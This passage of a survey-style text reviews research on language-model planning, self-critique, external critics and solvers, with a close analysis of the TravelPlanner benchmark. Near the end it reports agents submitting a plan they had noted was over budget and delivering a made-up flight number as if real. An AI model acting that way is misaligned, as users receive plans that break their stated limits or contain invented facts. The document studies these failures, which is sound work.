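It usually takes far less work to check a finished plan than to find one, so a model might be able to catch mistakes that it can't avoid making. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this idea with GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds:

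- In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers by basic arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, it has to colour a network of points so that no two connected points share a colour, using a limited number of colours.
- Blocksworld, the block-stacking task from the chain-of-thought experiments, is a problem in STRIPS planning, a standard format that specifies what must be true before each action and what the action changes.
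- Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with the names of actions and objects disguised.

GPT-4 had up to 15 rounds per problem, and its prompt included all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. In one version, GPT-4 also judged and criticised the answers. In others, a conventional program checked them and reported the first error, every error, or only that the answer was wrong. Stechly and colleagues also tried dropping the feedback and the history, and simply repeated the original prompt until the program accepted an answer.

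| GPT-4 | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound checker, "wrong" only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound checker, first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| Sound checker, all errors | not tested | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Same prompt 15 times, sound checker | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
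| Same prompt 25 times, sound checker | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Self-critique did worse than a single answer on every task except Blocksworld. To find out why, the researchers gave GPT-4 a separate set of good and bad solutions to judge.

| GPT-4's judgements | Good solutions rejected | Bad solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
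| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of good solutions and 6.5% of bad ones, so its approval was no evidence that a solution was good. Because it rejected nearly everything, the loop usually ran out of rounds and returned the last attempt. Accuracy fell from 16% to 2%, so the later attempts must have been much worse than the first. The criticism probably contributed to this, because GPT-4 often described two points of the same colour as connected when they weren't. A trip planner that invented a hotel rule would make the same kind of mistake. In Blocksworld, by contrast, GPT-4 accepted most good plans and rejected most bad ones, and self-critique helped.

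#### How much the detail of the feedback mattered

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback mattered little, and that most of the improvement came from many guesses and a sound checker. This conclusion fits the results on three of the four problems. In graph colouring, fifteen fresh attempts did as well as any kind of feedback and used far fewer tokens, because the prompt didn't grow with each round.

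In Blocksworld, by contrast, naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, while even 25 fresh attempts reached only 72%. A message about an illegal move shows where the plan went wrong, and the model may be able to keep everything before that point. In graph colouring, changing the colour of one point can create conflicts with several others, so knowing about one bad connection helps less. Trip planning could resemble either case, because a hotel's minimum stay affects only the hotel, but a budget violation could involve any purchase.

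#### Asking the checker to think step by step

In an appendix, Stechly and colleagues report asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before judging an answer. In the Game of 24, this raised the accuracy of its judgements from 87% to almost 99%, and that of the whole loop from 3% to 32%, close to the 38% achieved with a sound checker. The checking used 17 times as many output tokens. In graph colouring, however, GPT-4 still rejected 60% of good solutions, and the loop solved no problems. Accuracy in Blocksworld barely changed, at 53%.

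### Correction without outside information

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found similar problems outside planning. The paper calls self-correction "intrinsic" when a model reviews and revises its answer without outside feedback. It compares this with a version in which the model stopped once its answer matched the true answer, as in Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment, and so never revised a correct answer.

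| Test and model | One answer | After two rounds of intrinsic self-correction | True answer decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| CommonSenseQA, GPT-4 | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-3.5 | 26.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4 | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

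Using the true answer as feedback also makes a multiple-choice test like CommonSenseQA much easier, because a model that is told its answer is wrong can rule out that option. Without this feedback, GPT-3.5 changed more correct answers to wrong ones on GSM8K than wrong answers to correct ones. Rewording the request for criticism didn't solve this problem for GPT-4 Turbo or Llama 2.

Huang and colleagues also tested self-correction on a writing task in which the text has to include a set of given concepts. An earlier study had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0, but its request for criticism explained the task better than its original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put clearer instructions in the original prompt, the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. An agent that forgets the pet rule may therefore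 benefit more from a clearer request than from reviewing its own answer.

Self-critique can also fail because the model can't find its mistake, even if it could fix it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2024) reports this pattern in logical reasoning, and also that a small classifier trained on other kinds of problems located mistakes better than a prompted large model.

### A checking procedure that worked

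Later work by Google DeepMind contradicts part of this account. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) tested 2024 models, mainly Gemini 1.5 Pro, on planning problems. The planning prompt contained 16 solved examples. The checking prompt contained the formal rules of the domain and instructions to look up each action's preconditions, verify that they hold, and write out the resulting state. If the model found a mistake, it tried again with its earlier plans and criticisms in the prompt, up to ten times.

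| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First plan | Self-critique | Sound checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics (deliveries by truck and plane) | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Logistics, harder problems | 18.9% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Mini-grid (rooms, keys and doors) | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |
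| Mini-grid, harder problems | 39.7% | 43.5% | 52.3% |

When the model judged each plan five times and took a majority vote, accuracy on the smaller Blocksworld problems reached 89.3%, almost as high as with the sound checker. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gained more than 20 points on these problems from self-critique, but Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve.

Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the checking prompt, using a separate set of Blocksworld problems on which the first plan was right about 56% of the time. The full prompt raised accuracy to 79.5%. Removing the domain rules lowered it to 74.4%, and removing the three steps as well lowered it to 64.0%. When the prompt just asked the model to "verify the plan as chain-of-thought", accuracy was 57.5%, barely higher than for the first plans.

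So a general request to check the plan was almost useless here. Self-critique raised GPT-4's Blocksworld accuracy by 15 points, while a detailed checking procedure raised Gemini's by 36 on problems of similar size. The newer model may account for some of the difference, but the ablations show that the procedure was essential. An equivalent prompt for trip planning would ask the model to copy out each hotel's rules, add up the costs line by line and compare each result with the request. Nobody has shown that this works as well for travel, where the rules are less uniform than in Blocksworld.

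The remaining errors were mostly bad plans that the model accepted. They matter more than the small gap in accuracy suggests, because self-critique leaves the user with good and bad plans that the model has approved alike, whereas a sound checker shows which plans have passed.

Training can also make a model better at judging solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models to check their own solutions, and afterwards even small models did so much more accurately. The trained models could also judge another model's solutions.

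### Programs that criticise the plan

Stechly and colleagues recommend leaving the checking to external programs where possible. Their research group described this design, called LLM-Modulo, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). A language model proposes a plan, and programs called critics each check one kind of constraint. Another program combines the errors they find into a new prompt for the model. In one TravelPlanner example, the feedback was that the room broke the minimum-nights rule and that a breakfast on day 3 wasn't in the data.

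Two studies tested the design on TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests, with all the travel information supplied in the prompt. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (Gundawar, Verma and colleagues, 2024) used the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo models, and *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) used the other three in the table.

| Final pass rate | One plan | Up to ten rounds with critics |
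|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4.4% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 23.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 25.0% |

With GPT-4o-mini, chain-of-thought reached 2.2% and ReAct 0%, so the critics helped far more than either prompting method. For GPT-4 Turbo, the micro pass rate for the user's requirements rose only from 51.9% to 62.1%, while the final pass rate rose almost fivefold. The critics keep sending a plan back until it has no violations left, so they can turn a plan that breaks only a few constraints into one that passes.

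The comparison is uneven, though, because the critics were the benchmark's own scoring code, so their feedback showed the model exactly what the grader would reject. The model also had ten attempts instead of one. Neither study included the control that had done so well in graph colouring, in which the model writes fresh plans and the critics are used only to pick one that passes.

At least three-quarters of the requests still ended without a valid plan. The study counts GPT-4 Turbo as delivering a plan for every request, so the count must include plans that the critics rejected in the last round. The design guarantees that every plan is correct only if the system withholds the rejected ones.

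#### What the critics should return

Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues tried different kinds of feedback on a task in which GPT-4o-mini had to find a meeting time that suited everyone. Telling the model only that a time didn't work was consistently worse than listing the conflicts, but naming just the first conflict worked about as well as naming them all. Adding "Think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy after ten rounds from 61.6% to 68.5%, so chain-of-thought can apparently help even when a program does the checking.

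They also tried removing an option from the prompt once a critic had ruled it out. For example, a hotel with a seven-night minimum was dropped from the list if the traveller was staying for five. This raised GPT-4o's final pass rate on TravelPlanner from 21.1% to 36.1%, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 12.2% to 12.7%. In the dog trip, the program would delete hotel A after the first failure, so the agent couldn't choose it again even if it failed to use the critic's feedback. The technique can't handle a budget violation in the same way, because going over budget doesn't rule out any one option.

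The benefit of feedback also depends on the model having a nearly correct plan. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), which used a checker to help repair plans, found that specific outside feedback occasionally fixed a nearly correct plan but didn't reliably produce plans where the model had none.

### Blocking bad choices in advance

A program can also restrict the model's choices during planning. In *Formal-LLM* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024), a developer writes the constraints as an automaton, a machine that moves among states and allows only certain actions in each. At every step, the program shows the model the allowed actions, and the model picks one. If no action is left, the program goes back to an earlier choice and removes the option that led to the dead end.

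In the dog trip, the model might pick the flight. The automaton would then be in a state with $120 left after meals, and no hotel would be available at $60 a night. The program would return to the choice of transport and remove the flight, without relying on the model to detect the error or avoid repeating it. But each state has to record how much money is left, so a budget could require very many states.

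Li, Hua and colleagues tested the method on OpenAGI, a set of tasks that require combining image and text tools. A plan is invalid if, for example, it gives text to a tool that only takes images. GPT-4 produced valid plans 53% of the time with a plain prompt, 76% with examples and 100% with the automaton. The average quality of the results was 0.20, 0.47 and 0.49 respectively, so most of the improvement in quality came from the examples. The automaton can exclude plans that break the rules, but the model still has to choose a good plan from the valid ones.

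A developer can go further and write the whole workflow in ordinary code, which sets the order of the steps and calls the model only for limited jobs such as interpreting a request. This prevents the model from skipping a check, but it works only for tasks whose steps the developer can foresee.

### Translating the request for a solver

In the designs described so far, the language model searches for the plan. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, use a solver for this search. The language model first turns the request into a list of steps, such as setting a variable for each journey and requiring the last journey to fall on the last day. It then turns each step into code for Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. Given enough time, Z3 will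 find a solution if one exists, and it can otherwise prove that there is none.

| TravelPlanner, 180 validation requests | Plan delivered | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, planning directly | 100% | 4.4% |
| o1-preview, planning directly | 100% | 10.0% |
| Mistral Large with solver | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4 with solver | 95.0% | 93.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus with solver | 96.1% | 93.3% |

On the 1,000 test requests, Claude 3 Opus with the solver reached 93.9%. Hao and colleagues also cite 65% for LLM-Modulo with o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. That is far above the results for older models with critics, but well below the 93.9% with the solver. So the best pass rates without a solver also came from a system in which a program did the checking.

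The solver is also useful when no plan exists. If the dog's owner had only $590, ten failed attempts by a language model would not show whether the trip was impossible or just hard to plan. Z3 can identify a set of conflicting constraints, which the language model can use to suggest a change, such as a larger budget. Hao and colleagues tested this on 39 impossible requests with simulated users, some of whom refused to change a particular requirement. The system found an acceptable trip in 78.6% of cases on average, compared with 25.2% without the solver.

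The search can be slow. Hao and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per request, and 1.3% of requests ran out of time, though a typical successful search took less than a minute. Problems with more cities or fewer valid plans could take much longer.

#### Frontier models with and without solvers

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stronger models still benefit. Its benchmark has 329 problems of 39 types, including scheduling, graph colouring and placing queens on a chessboard. The model has to give a solution that meets every constraint or correctly state that none exists. In one condition the model could only answer, and in the other it could also run Python code, including general-purpose solvers, for up to eight rounds.

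| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.5% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 31.9% |

Pati and colleagues report an average gain of 28 points for six leading models, but the average across all twelve models they tested is about 20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most, partly because it ran without extended thinking and so had little chance to work through the problems on its own. Without tools, it was right 72% of the time about whether a solution existed, but it often couldn't produce one that met every constraint.

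The scores without tools are also lower than they would be on a random sample, because Pati and colleagues included only problems that at least one frontier model had failed. On an easier set, GPT-5.5 scored 87.6% without tools and 91.7% with them.

Here the models had to write the solver code themselves, with no worked examples for each kind of constraint. The weaker results for gpt-oss-120b show that access to a solver doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. Cutting the limit on rounds of code correction from eight to four lowered some models' accuracy by as much as 37 points.

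### When a constraint is missing or wrong

The main objection to all these designs is that someone has to write the constraints correctly. A sound checker guarantees only that a plan meets the constraints in its code. If the code for the dog trip leaves out the pet rule, the checker will accept driving to hotel C, and a solver that minimizes cost will choose it. If the code requires the total to be less than $600 instead of at most $600, the solver will prove that no valid trip exists. The system might then advise the traveller to spend more, although a plan within the original budget existed.

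Benchmarks largely hide this problem when the critics and the grader use the same code. Gundawar, Verma and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with only some of the critics, which gives some idea of what happens when the critics check less than the grader does. The final pass rate was 5.0% with all the critics, 2.8% with only the commonsense critics, 1.6% with only those for the user's requirements and 1.1% with only the format check. The differences are only a few plans out of 180, but they go in the expected direction.

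A faulty checker can also reject good plans. The original scoring code for the calendar task compared each answer with a single stored solution, although some problems had several. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues rewrote it to accept every valid meeting time. If they had used the original code as a critic, it would have sent correct answers back to the model for revision.

When a model uses a solver, it can make mistakes in translating the request into code. Ten of the 130 plans that Mistral Large delivered on the validation requests were wrong, even though each satisfied the code the model had written. Claude 3 Opus delivered five wrong plans out of 173. Hao and colleagues got these results using detailed examples they had written, based on three travel requests. When GPT-4o paraphrased the instructions and examples, GPT-4's pass rate fell from 93.3% to 86.7%.

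Language models can help write constraints. GPT-4 Turbo wrote critics for TravelPlanner that matched the existing ones after small corrections to the code. But a developer working on a new task would have no existing critics to compare them with. A model also can't write a constraint for a requirement that the traveller never mentions, such as not wanting to drive at night.

Even so, written constraints have an advantage over a model's judgement, because a developer can test them before anyone relies on them and reuse them once they work. For the dog trip, the developer would run all six combinations through the checker, which should accept driving to hotel B and reject the other five.

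## The TravelPlanner comparison of four planning strategies

Several of the studies of critics and solvers took their travel requests from the TravelPlanner benchmark. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, Xie and colleagues also compared direct prompting, chain-of-thought, ReAct and Reflexion on the same requests. The comparison directly tests whether the strategies help when a plan must meet every constraint to pass.

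### Requests, tools and constraints

TravelPlanner has 1,225 requests for trips in March 2022, divided into 45 for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for the main test. Three-day trips visit one city, five-day trips visit two and seven-day trips visit three.

An agent has six search tools, for cities, flights, driving distances, restaurants, attractions and accommodation. They draw on a fixed database of nearly four million records, much of it artificial. Xie and colleagues took real restaurants and Airbnb listings, assigned them to cities at random, and gave them random cuisines and house rules. They calculated each air fare by multiplying the distance by a random factor. A model therefore can't plan from memory and has to read the records.

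The shuffling left some listings with misleading names, such as a "Brooklyn Home" in Atlanta. The scoring program treats such mismatches as errors. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026), which describes a multi-agent planner, attributes 41 of the planner's 637 failed plans to them.

Eight commonsense constraints apply to every request. The plan may use only places and flights from the database, must include everything essential, such as a night's accommodation, and must keep each day's activities in the right city. The route between cities must make sense, and the forms of transport must not conflict, as they would if the traveller drove their own car there and flew back. No restaurant or attraction may appear twice, and each stay must meet the hotel's minimum length.

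The other constraints are the user's needs. An easy request comes from one traveller with a budget. A medium request comes from a group and adds one need, which can be a cuisine, a type of room or a house rule such as allowing pets. A hard request has three needs besides the budget, which can include a ban on flying or driving.

Twenty graduate students between them wrote a valid plan for every request, so every request can be met. Xie and colleagues then reset each budget based on the cost of the student's plan, because the original budgets might have been generous enough to make the task easy. The students took about 12 minutes on average to write each plan.

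GPT-4 Turbo converts each agent's plan into a structured format for scoring, and a program then checks each constraint. The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University states on the benchmark's project page that plans with invented or missing information don't count towards the pass rates for the user's requirements. A plan with one invented restaurant therefore gets no credit for staying within the budget.

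### Searching and planning separately

The benchmark has two modes. In the two-stage mode, the agent first collects information in a ReAct loop, saves what it needs in a notebook, and then writes the plan directly from its notes. The agent has at most 30 steps, and the run ends early after three failed or three identical actions in a row. GPT-4 Turbo passed 0.6% of the test requests in this mode, and the four other models passed none. All five models collected information with ReAct, so these figures can't be used to compare it with another method.

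In the sole-planning mode, the prompt names the cities to visit and supplies all the information needed to plan the trip. GPT-4 Turbo's final pass rate rose to 4.4%. The share of its plans that used only real entries from the database rose from about 34% to 76%, and the share with nothing missing rose from about 55% to 96%. Poor searching had caused much of the trouble in the two-stage mode. The reference plans for seven-day trips required four flight searches, but the agent saved the results of only 0.8 on average.

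Xie and colleagues compared the four strategies only in the sole-planning mode. This gave all four the same travel information, which a fair comparison requires, but it also removed ReAct's main advantage, the ability to look things up.

### What ReAct and Reflexion could do

Direct prompting gave the model the request, the travel information and a sample plan to show the format. Chain-of-thought added "Let's think step by step."

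The ReAct and Reflexion prompts gave the agent two actions. One took a plan for a single day and returned its cost, and the other submitted the finished plan. The agent had to keep the running total itself, and no observation could show that a plan broke a hotel's minimum stay or pet rule. In the dog trip, the agent would get the correct price for a day at hotel A but no warning about the three-night minimum.

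Reflexion also had a model that commented on earlier unsuccessful attempts. The paper's appendix doesn't mention an evaluator that checked the remaining constraints, and the benchmark's rules forbid giving an agent its scoring criteria directly. The Reflexion agents in the original experiments had much more help, because a game or the true answer often showed that an attempt had failed.

The ReAct and Reflexion prompt was also the only one that included an instruction to vary meals and attractions, which covers two of the eight commonsense constraints.

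Xie and colleagues call the experiment zero-shot, but the sample plan is a kind of example, and a poor one. The user asked for a week in Illinois without flights, whereas the sample is a three-day trip to Charlotte with two flights. It also includes two meals at the same café, which breaks the rule against repeating restaurants. The sample was meant to show only the format, but Verma and colleagues found that ReAct agents on ALFWorld depended heavily on how well their examples matched the task.

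### Four strategies with GPT-3.5 Turbo

The only model that Xie and colleagues ran with all four strategies was GPT-3.5 Turbo. These are its results on the 1,000 test requests.

| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Direct | Chain-of-thought | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan delivered | 100% | 100% | 81.6% | 92.1% |
| Commonsense constraints, micro | 59.5% | 64.4% | 45.9% | 52.1% |
| Commonsense constraints, macro | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
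| User's needs, micro | 9.5% | 9.8% | 10.7% | 9.9% |
| User's needs, macro | 4.4% | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
| Final pass rate | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The final pass rates correspond to 6, 4, 7 and 6 successful plans out of 1,000 requests. With a true success rate of 0.6%, the standard error is √(0.006 × 0.994 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.24 percentage points, so the 0.3-point gap between the best and worst strategies could easily be chance. On the validation requests, ReAct produced one successful plan and the other three strategies produced none.

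The experiment also had little chance of detecting a moderate improvement. If a strategy had doubled the true success rate from 0.6% to 1.2%, a test of this size would usually have missed it. But the results make a large benefit unlikely, since a strategy with a true success rate of 3% would have produced about 30 successful plans.

Some differences in the other measures are too large to be chance. Chain-of-thought plans met about 390 more commonsense constraints, out of 8,000, than plans from direct prompting. But only 23 chain-of-thought plans met all eight commonsense constraints, compared with 27 from direct prompting, so the extra successes came mostly in plans that still broke another constraint.

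ReAct's micro rate is low partly because it failed to deliver a plan for 184 requests. The plans it did deliver met about 56% of the commonsense constraints, and Reflexion's met about 57%, both close to the 59.5% for direct prompting. The additional steps seem to have given the agents more chances to get stuck without improving the finished plans.

#### How much the set-up held the model back

*Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?* (Chen, Pesaranghader and colleagues, 2024) tested direct prompting with the same model and the same test requests. Removing irrelevant material from the travel information raised the final pass rate from 0.6% to 2.7%. Adding one solved example raised it to 4.9%, and adding a second raised it to 6.5%. With four or five examples, the rate fell to between 5% and 6%.

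GPT-3.5 Turbo could therefore solve about ten times as many requests as it did in the original comparison, without any reasoning, actions or reflections. Its original near-zero scores came partly from the long input and the lack of good examples. Comparing the strategies with the cleaner input would have been more informative, because there would have been enough successful plans to reveal a difference. Chen and colleagues used only direct prompting because the strategies had performed about equally in the original comparison.

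### Reflexion with GPT-4 Turbo

An appendix to the TravelPlanner paper gives one more comparison, between direct prompting and Reflexion with GPT-4 Turbo on the 180 validation requests.

| GPT-4 Turbo | Direct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Plan delivered | 100% | 80.6% |
| Commonsense constraints, micro | 80.4% | 62.9% |
| Commonsense constraints, macro | 17.2% | 6.1% |
| User's needs, micro | 47.1% | 52.4% |
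| User's needs, macro | 22.2% | 40.0% |
| Final pass rate | 4.4% | 3.3% |

The final rates, eight plans against six, again show no clear difference. But with Reflexion, the number of plans that met all of the user's needs rose from 40 to 72, while the number that met all the commonsense constraints fell from 31 to 11. Neither change is likely to be due to chance.

One possible explanation is the cost tool. An agent that keeps checking each day's cost may be better at staying within the budget but worse at meeting the other requirements, for example by choosing the same cheap restaurant again. If so, the tool caused the change rather than the reflections, but Xie and colleagues didn't run GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct alone, which would have separated the two effects.

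The results might have been different if the agent had received reliable feedback on its mistakes. Chen and colleagues started with plans by GPT-3.5 Turbo, 7.2% of which passed, and had GPT-4 Turbo revise them up to four times. They varied the source of the feedback, which covered only the commonsense constraints.

| Source of feedback | Final pass rate after one revision | After four revisions |
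|---|---|---|
| Rules from the scoring program | 11.7% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9.4% | 6.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.9% | 7.8% |
| Random criticisms | 7.2% | 7.2% |

By the fourth revision, feedback from a language model had done no better than random feedback. In the first round, feedback from GPT-4 Turbo improved 34% of the plans but made 25% worse, whereas feedback from the rules improved 46% and made only 1% worse. The models often criticised plans that had no errors.

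### From single constraints to whole plans

The results also provide a check on the formula for joint success, pᵏ, in a real planning task. With direct prompting, GPT-4 Turbo met 80.6% of the commonsense constraints on the test requests. If it had an independent 80.6% chance of meeting each of the eight constraints, about 18% of its plans (0.806⁸) would meet them all. In the test, 15.2% of its plans did.

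In *IMAGINE*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) later ran other models on the same 1,000 requests with the information supplied. The next table adds three of their results, including one for Qwen3-8B, a small model they had trained for TravelPlanner.

| Model | Commonsense constraints met | All eight, predicted by p⁸ | All eight, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, direct | 59.5% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
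| GPT-3.5 Turbo, chain-of-thought | 64.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, direct | 80.6% | 17.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought | 84.2% | 25.2% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, chain-of-thought | 92.7% | 54.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after special training | 99.0% | 92.6% | 92.5% |

The formula fits surprisingly well, but partly by luck, because two errors nearly cancel out for GPT-4 Turbo. First, the formula assumes that all eight constraints are equally difficult, whereas GPT-4 Turbo's pass rates ranged from about 32% for minimum stays to 100% for not repeating attractions. Multiplying the eight separate rates gives only about 12%. Second, it assumes that failures are independent. The observed 15.2% is higher than 12%, which suggests that failures cluster somewhat, as they did in the instruction-following tests.

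The table also shows why GPT-3.5 Turbo was a poor choice for comparing strategies. Chain-of-thought raised its micro rate by 4.9 points, which according to the formula should add only 1.4 points to the share of plans that meet all eight constraints. The same improvement to GPT-4o's micro rate would raise that share from 25% to about 40%. A strategy that modestly helps with individual constraints could therefore greatly improve a stronger model's final pass rate without noticeably changing a weak model's.

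### How the plans failed

Xie and colleagues broke down GPT-4 Turbo's results by constraint. These are the pass rates for direct prompting in the sole-planning mode.

| Constraint | Easy requests | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only entries from the database | 76.4% | 71.5% | 79.3% |
| Nothing essential missing | 94.5% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Activities in the right city | 89.1% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
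| Reasonable route | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| No repeated restaurants | 91.1% | 89.8% | 87.8% |
| No repeated attractions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No conflicting transport | 60.1% | 56.5% | 87.5% |
| Minimum stay | 37.4% | 28.8% | 30.1% |
| Budget | 37.4% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| House rule | – | 31.5% | 43.6% |
| Cuisine | – | 57.5% | 46.7% |
| Room type | – | 45.7% | 56.7% |
| Ban on flying or driving | – | – | 77.5% |
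| Every constraint | 8.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% |

Minimum stays and budgets, both global constraints in Xie and colleagues' sense, were among the constraints that the plans broke most often. But house rules, which apply to one hotel at a time, had similarly low pass rates. On medium requests, the agent was slightly less likely to satisfy a house rule than to stay within the budget.

In one failed plan, a family of three needed a place to stay in Atlanta for two nights that accepted children under 10. The agent chose one that banned young children and required a stay of at least three nights. It could have ruled the place out on either ground by reading a single record, without looking ahead to later choices.

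Extra requirements didn't always make planning harder. The agent avoided conflicting transport much more often on hard requests than on easy ones, probably because many hard requests ban flying or driving, which leaves fewer ways to combine conflicting types of transport.

#### Errors that the agents didn't question

In the two-stage mode, many agents failed before they had the information they needed to plan. Invalid actions accounted for 37.3% of GPT-4 Turbo's tool-use errors, and repetitive loops for another 6.0%. The agents kept trying the same actions even after the environment reported that they were invalid or returned nothing.

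Wrong dates were a common cause. The database covers 2022, but in one example the agent searched for flights from Syracuse to Georgia in 2023. When the searches found nothing, it concluded that there were no flights and never checked the year. It then submitted a plan with the made-up flight number F1234567. An observation can correct a mistake only if the agent interprets it correctly, and an empty result could mean either a wrong date or a route with no flights.

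Agents made such mistakes even when they had the right information. In the sole-planning mode, one agent used the same flight number for the outward and return journeys, although its prompt contained both correct numbers. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the amount of information in the prompt, which is consistent with the improvement Chen and colleagues got by shortening it.

#### An agent that knew it was over budget

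Reflexion agents sometimes made choices that contradicted their own reasoning. They wrote that they needed to keep costs down, then picked items seemingly at random, including expensive ones. Xie and colleagues give this as a reason for Reflexion's lower delivery rate.

In one transcript, GPT-4 Turbo planned a three-day trip from Detroit to San Diego on a $3,000 budget. The cost tool priced the three days at $1,412, $721 and $1,114. The agent correctly added these up to $3,247 and noted that the plan was over budget. It switched to a cheaper lunch on the last day, which cut the total to $3,238, and then to a cheaper breakfast, which cut it to $3,216. It then decided that going slightly over budget might be acceptable and submitted the plan.

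The agent's arithmetic was right, and it identified the problem in time to fix it. But it treated the flights and hotel as fixed, although nothing had been booked, and looked for savings where little could be saved. It also ended up treating a hard constraint as a soft one.

These transcripts illustrate kinds of failure, but Xie and colleagues don't report how often most of them occurred.

### Greedy search as a baseline

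The TravelPlanner paper also includes a simple program that always takes the cheapest transport, restaurant and accommodation, and chooses attractions at random. It doesn't look ahead or check the finished plan.

| Test requests | Greedy search | GPT-4 Turbo, direct |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense constraints, micro | 72.0% | 80.6% |
| Commonsense constraints, macro | 0% | 15.2% |
| User's needs, micro | 52.4% | 44.3% |
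| User's needs, macro | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Final pass rate | 0% | 4.4% |

The greedy program satisfied the user's needs more often than GPT-4 Turbo but never produced a valid plan, probably because it repeats the cheapest restaurant in a city at every meal. In the dog trip, it would choose to drive and stay at hotel C, which bans the dog.

This baseline is a poor measure of what conventional software can do, since even a basic search program would avoid repeating a restaurant. The solver tested by Hao and colleagues, which passed over 90% of the requests, is a better one. But greedy search shows that an agent can often meet a budget without foresight, by choosing cheap options. The agent needs foresight when other constraints rule those options out. GPT-4 Turbo's low score on budgets is therefore weak evidence that it failed for lack of foresight.

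### Whether writing word by word prevents planning

Xie and colleagues attribute the failures on global constraints to models writing a plan one word at a time without first exploring alternatives. They call for strategies that backtrack or look ahead. However, they didn't test Tree of Thoughts, an existing method that explores several lines of reasoning, because it would have cost too much.

The explanation is too broad as it stands. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that a model can in principle produce any distribution of texts one token at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given those before it:

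P(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(rₙ | r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

A model can start with the right choice if its probability for the first token already takes the rest of the plan into account. For the dog trip, the model would write "drive" because its internal calculations had already ruled out any plan that starts with flying.

Training may not teach a model to do this. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to find routes on a map where several roads lead out from a centre and never branch again. Only the first step, choosing the road that leads to the destination, requires looking ahead. During training, however, the model is given the correct route up to each step it has to predict. It can get almost every step right by following the road it is already on, so it doesn't learn how to choose the road. Models failed at this simple task, and training them to predict several tokens at once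 solved the problem in some cases. On this account, the failure comes from how the models are trained, not from writing one word at a time.

#### Signs of planning ahead

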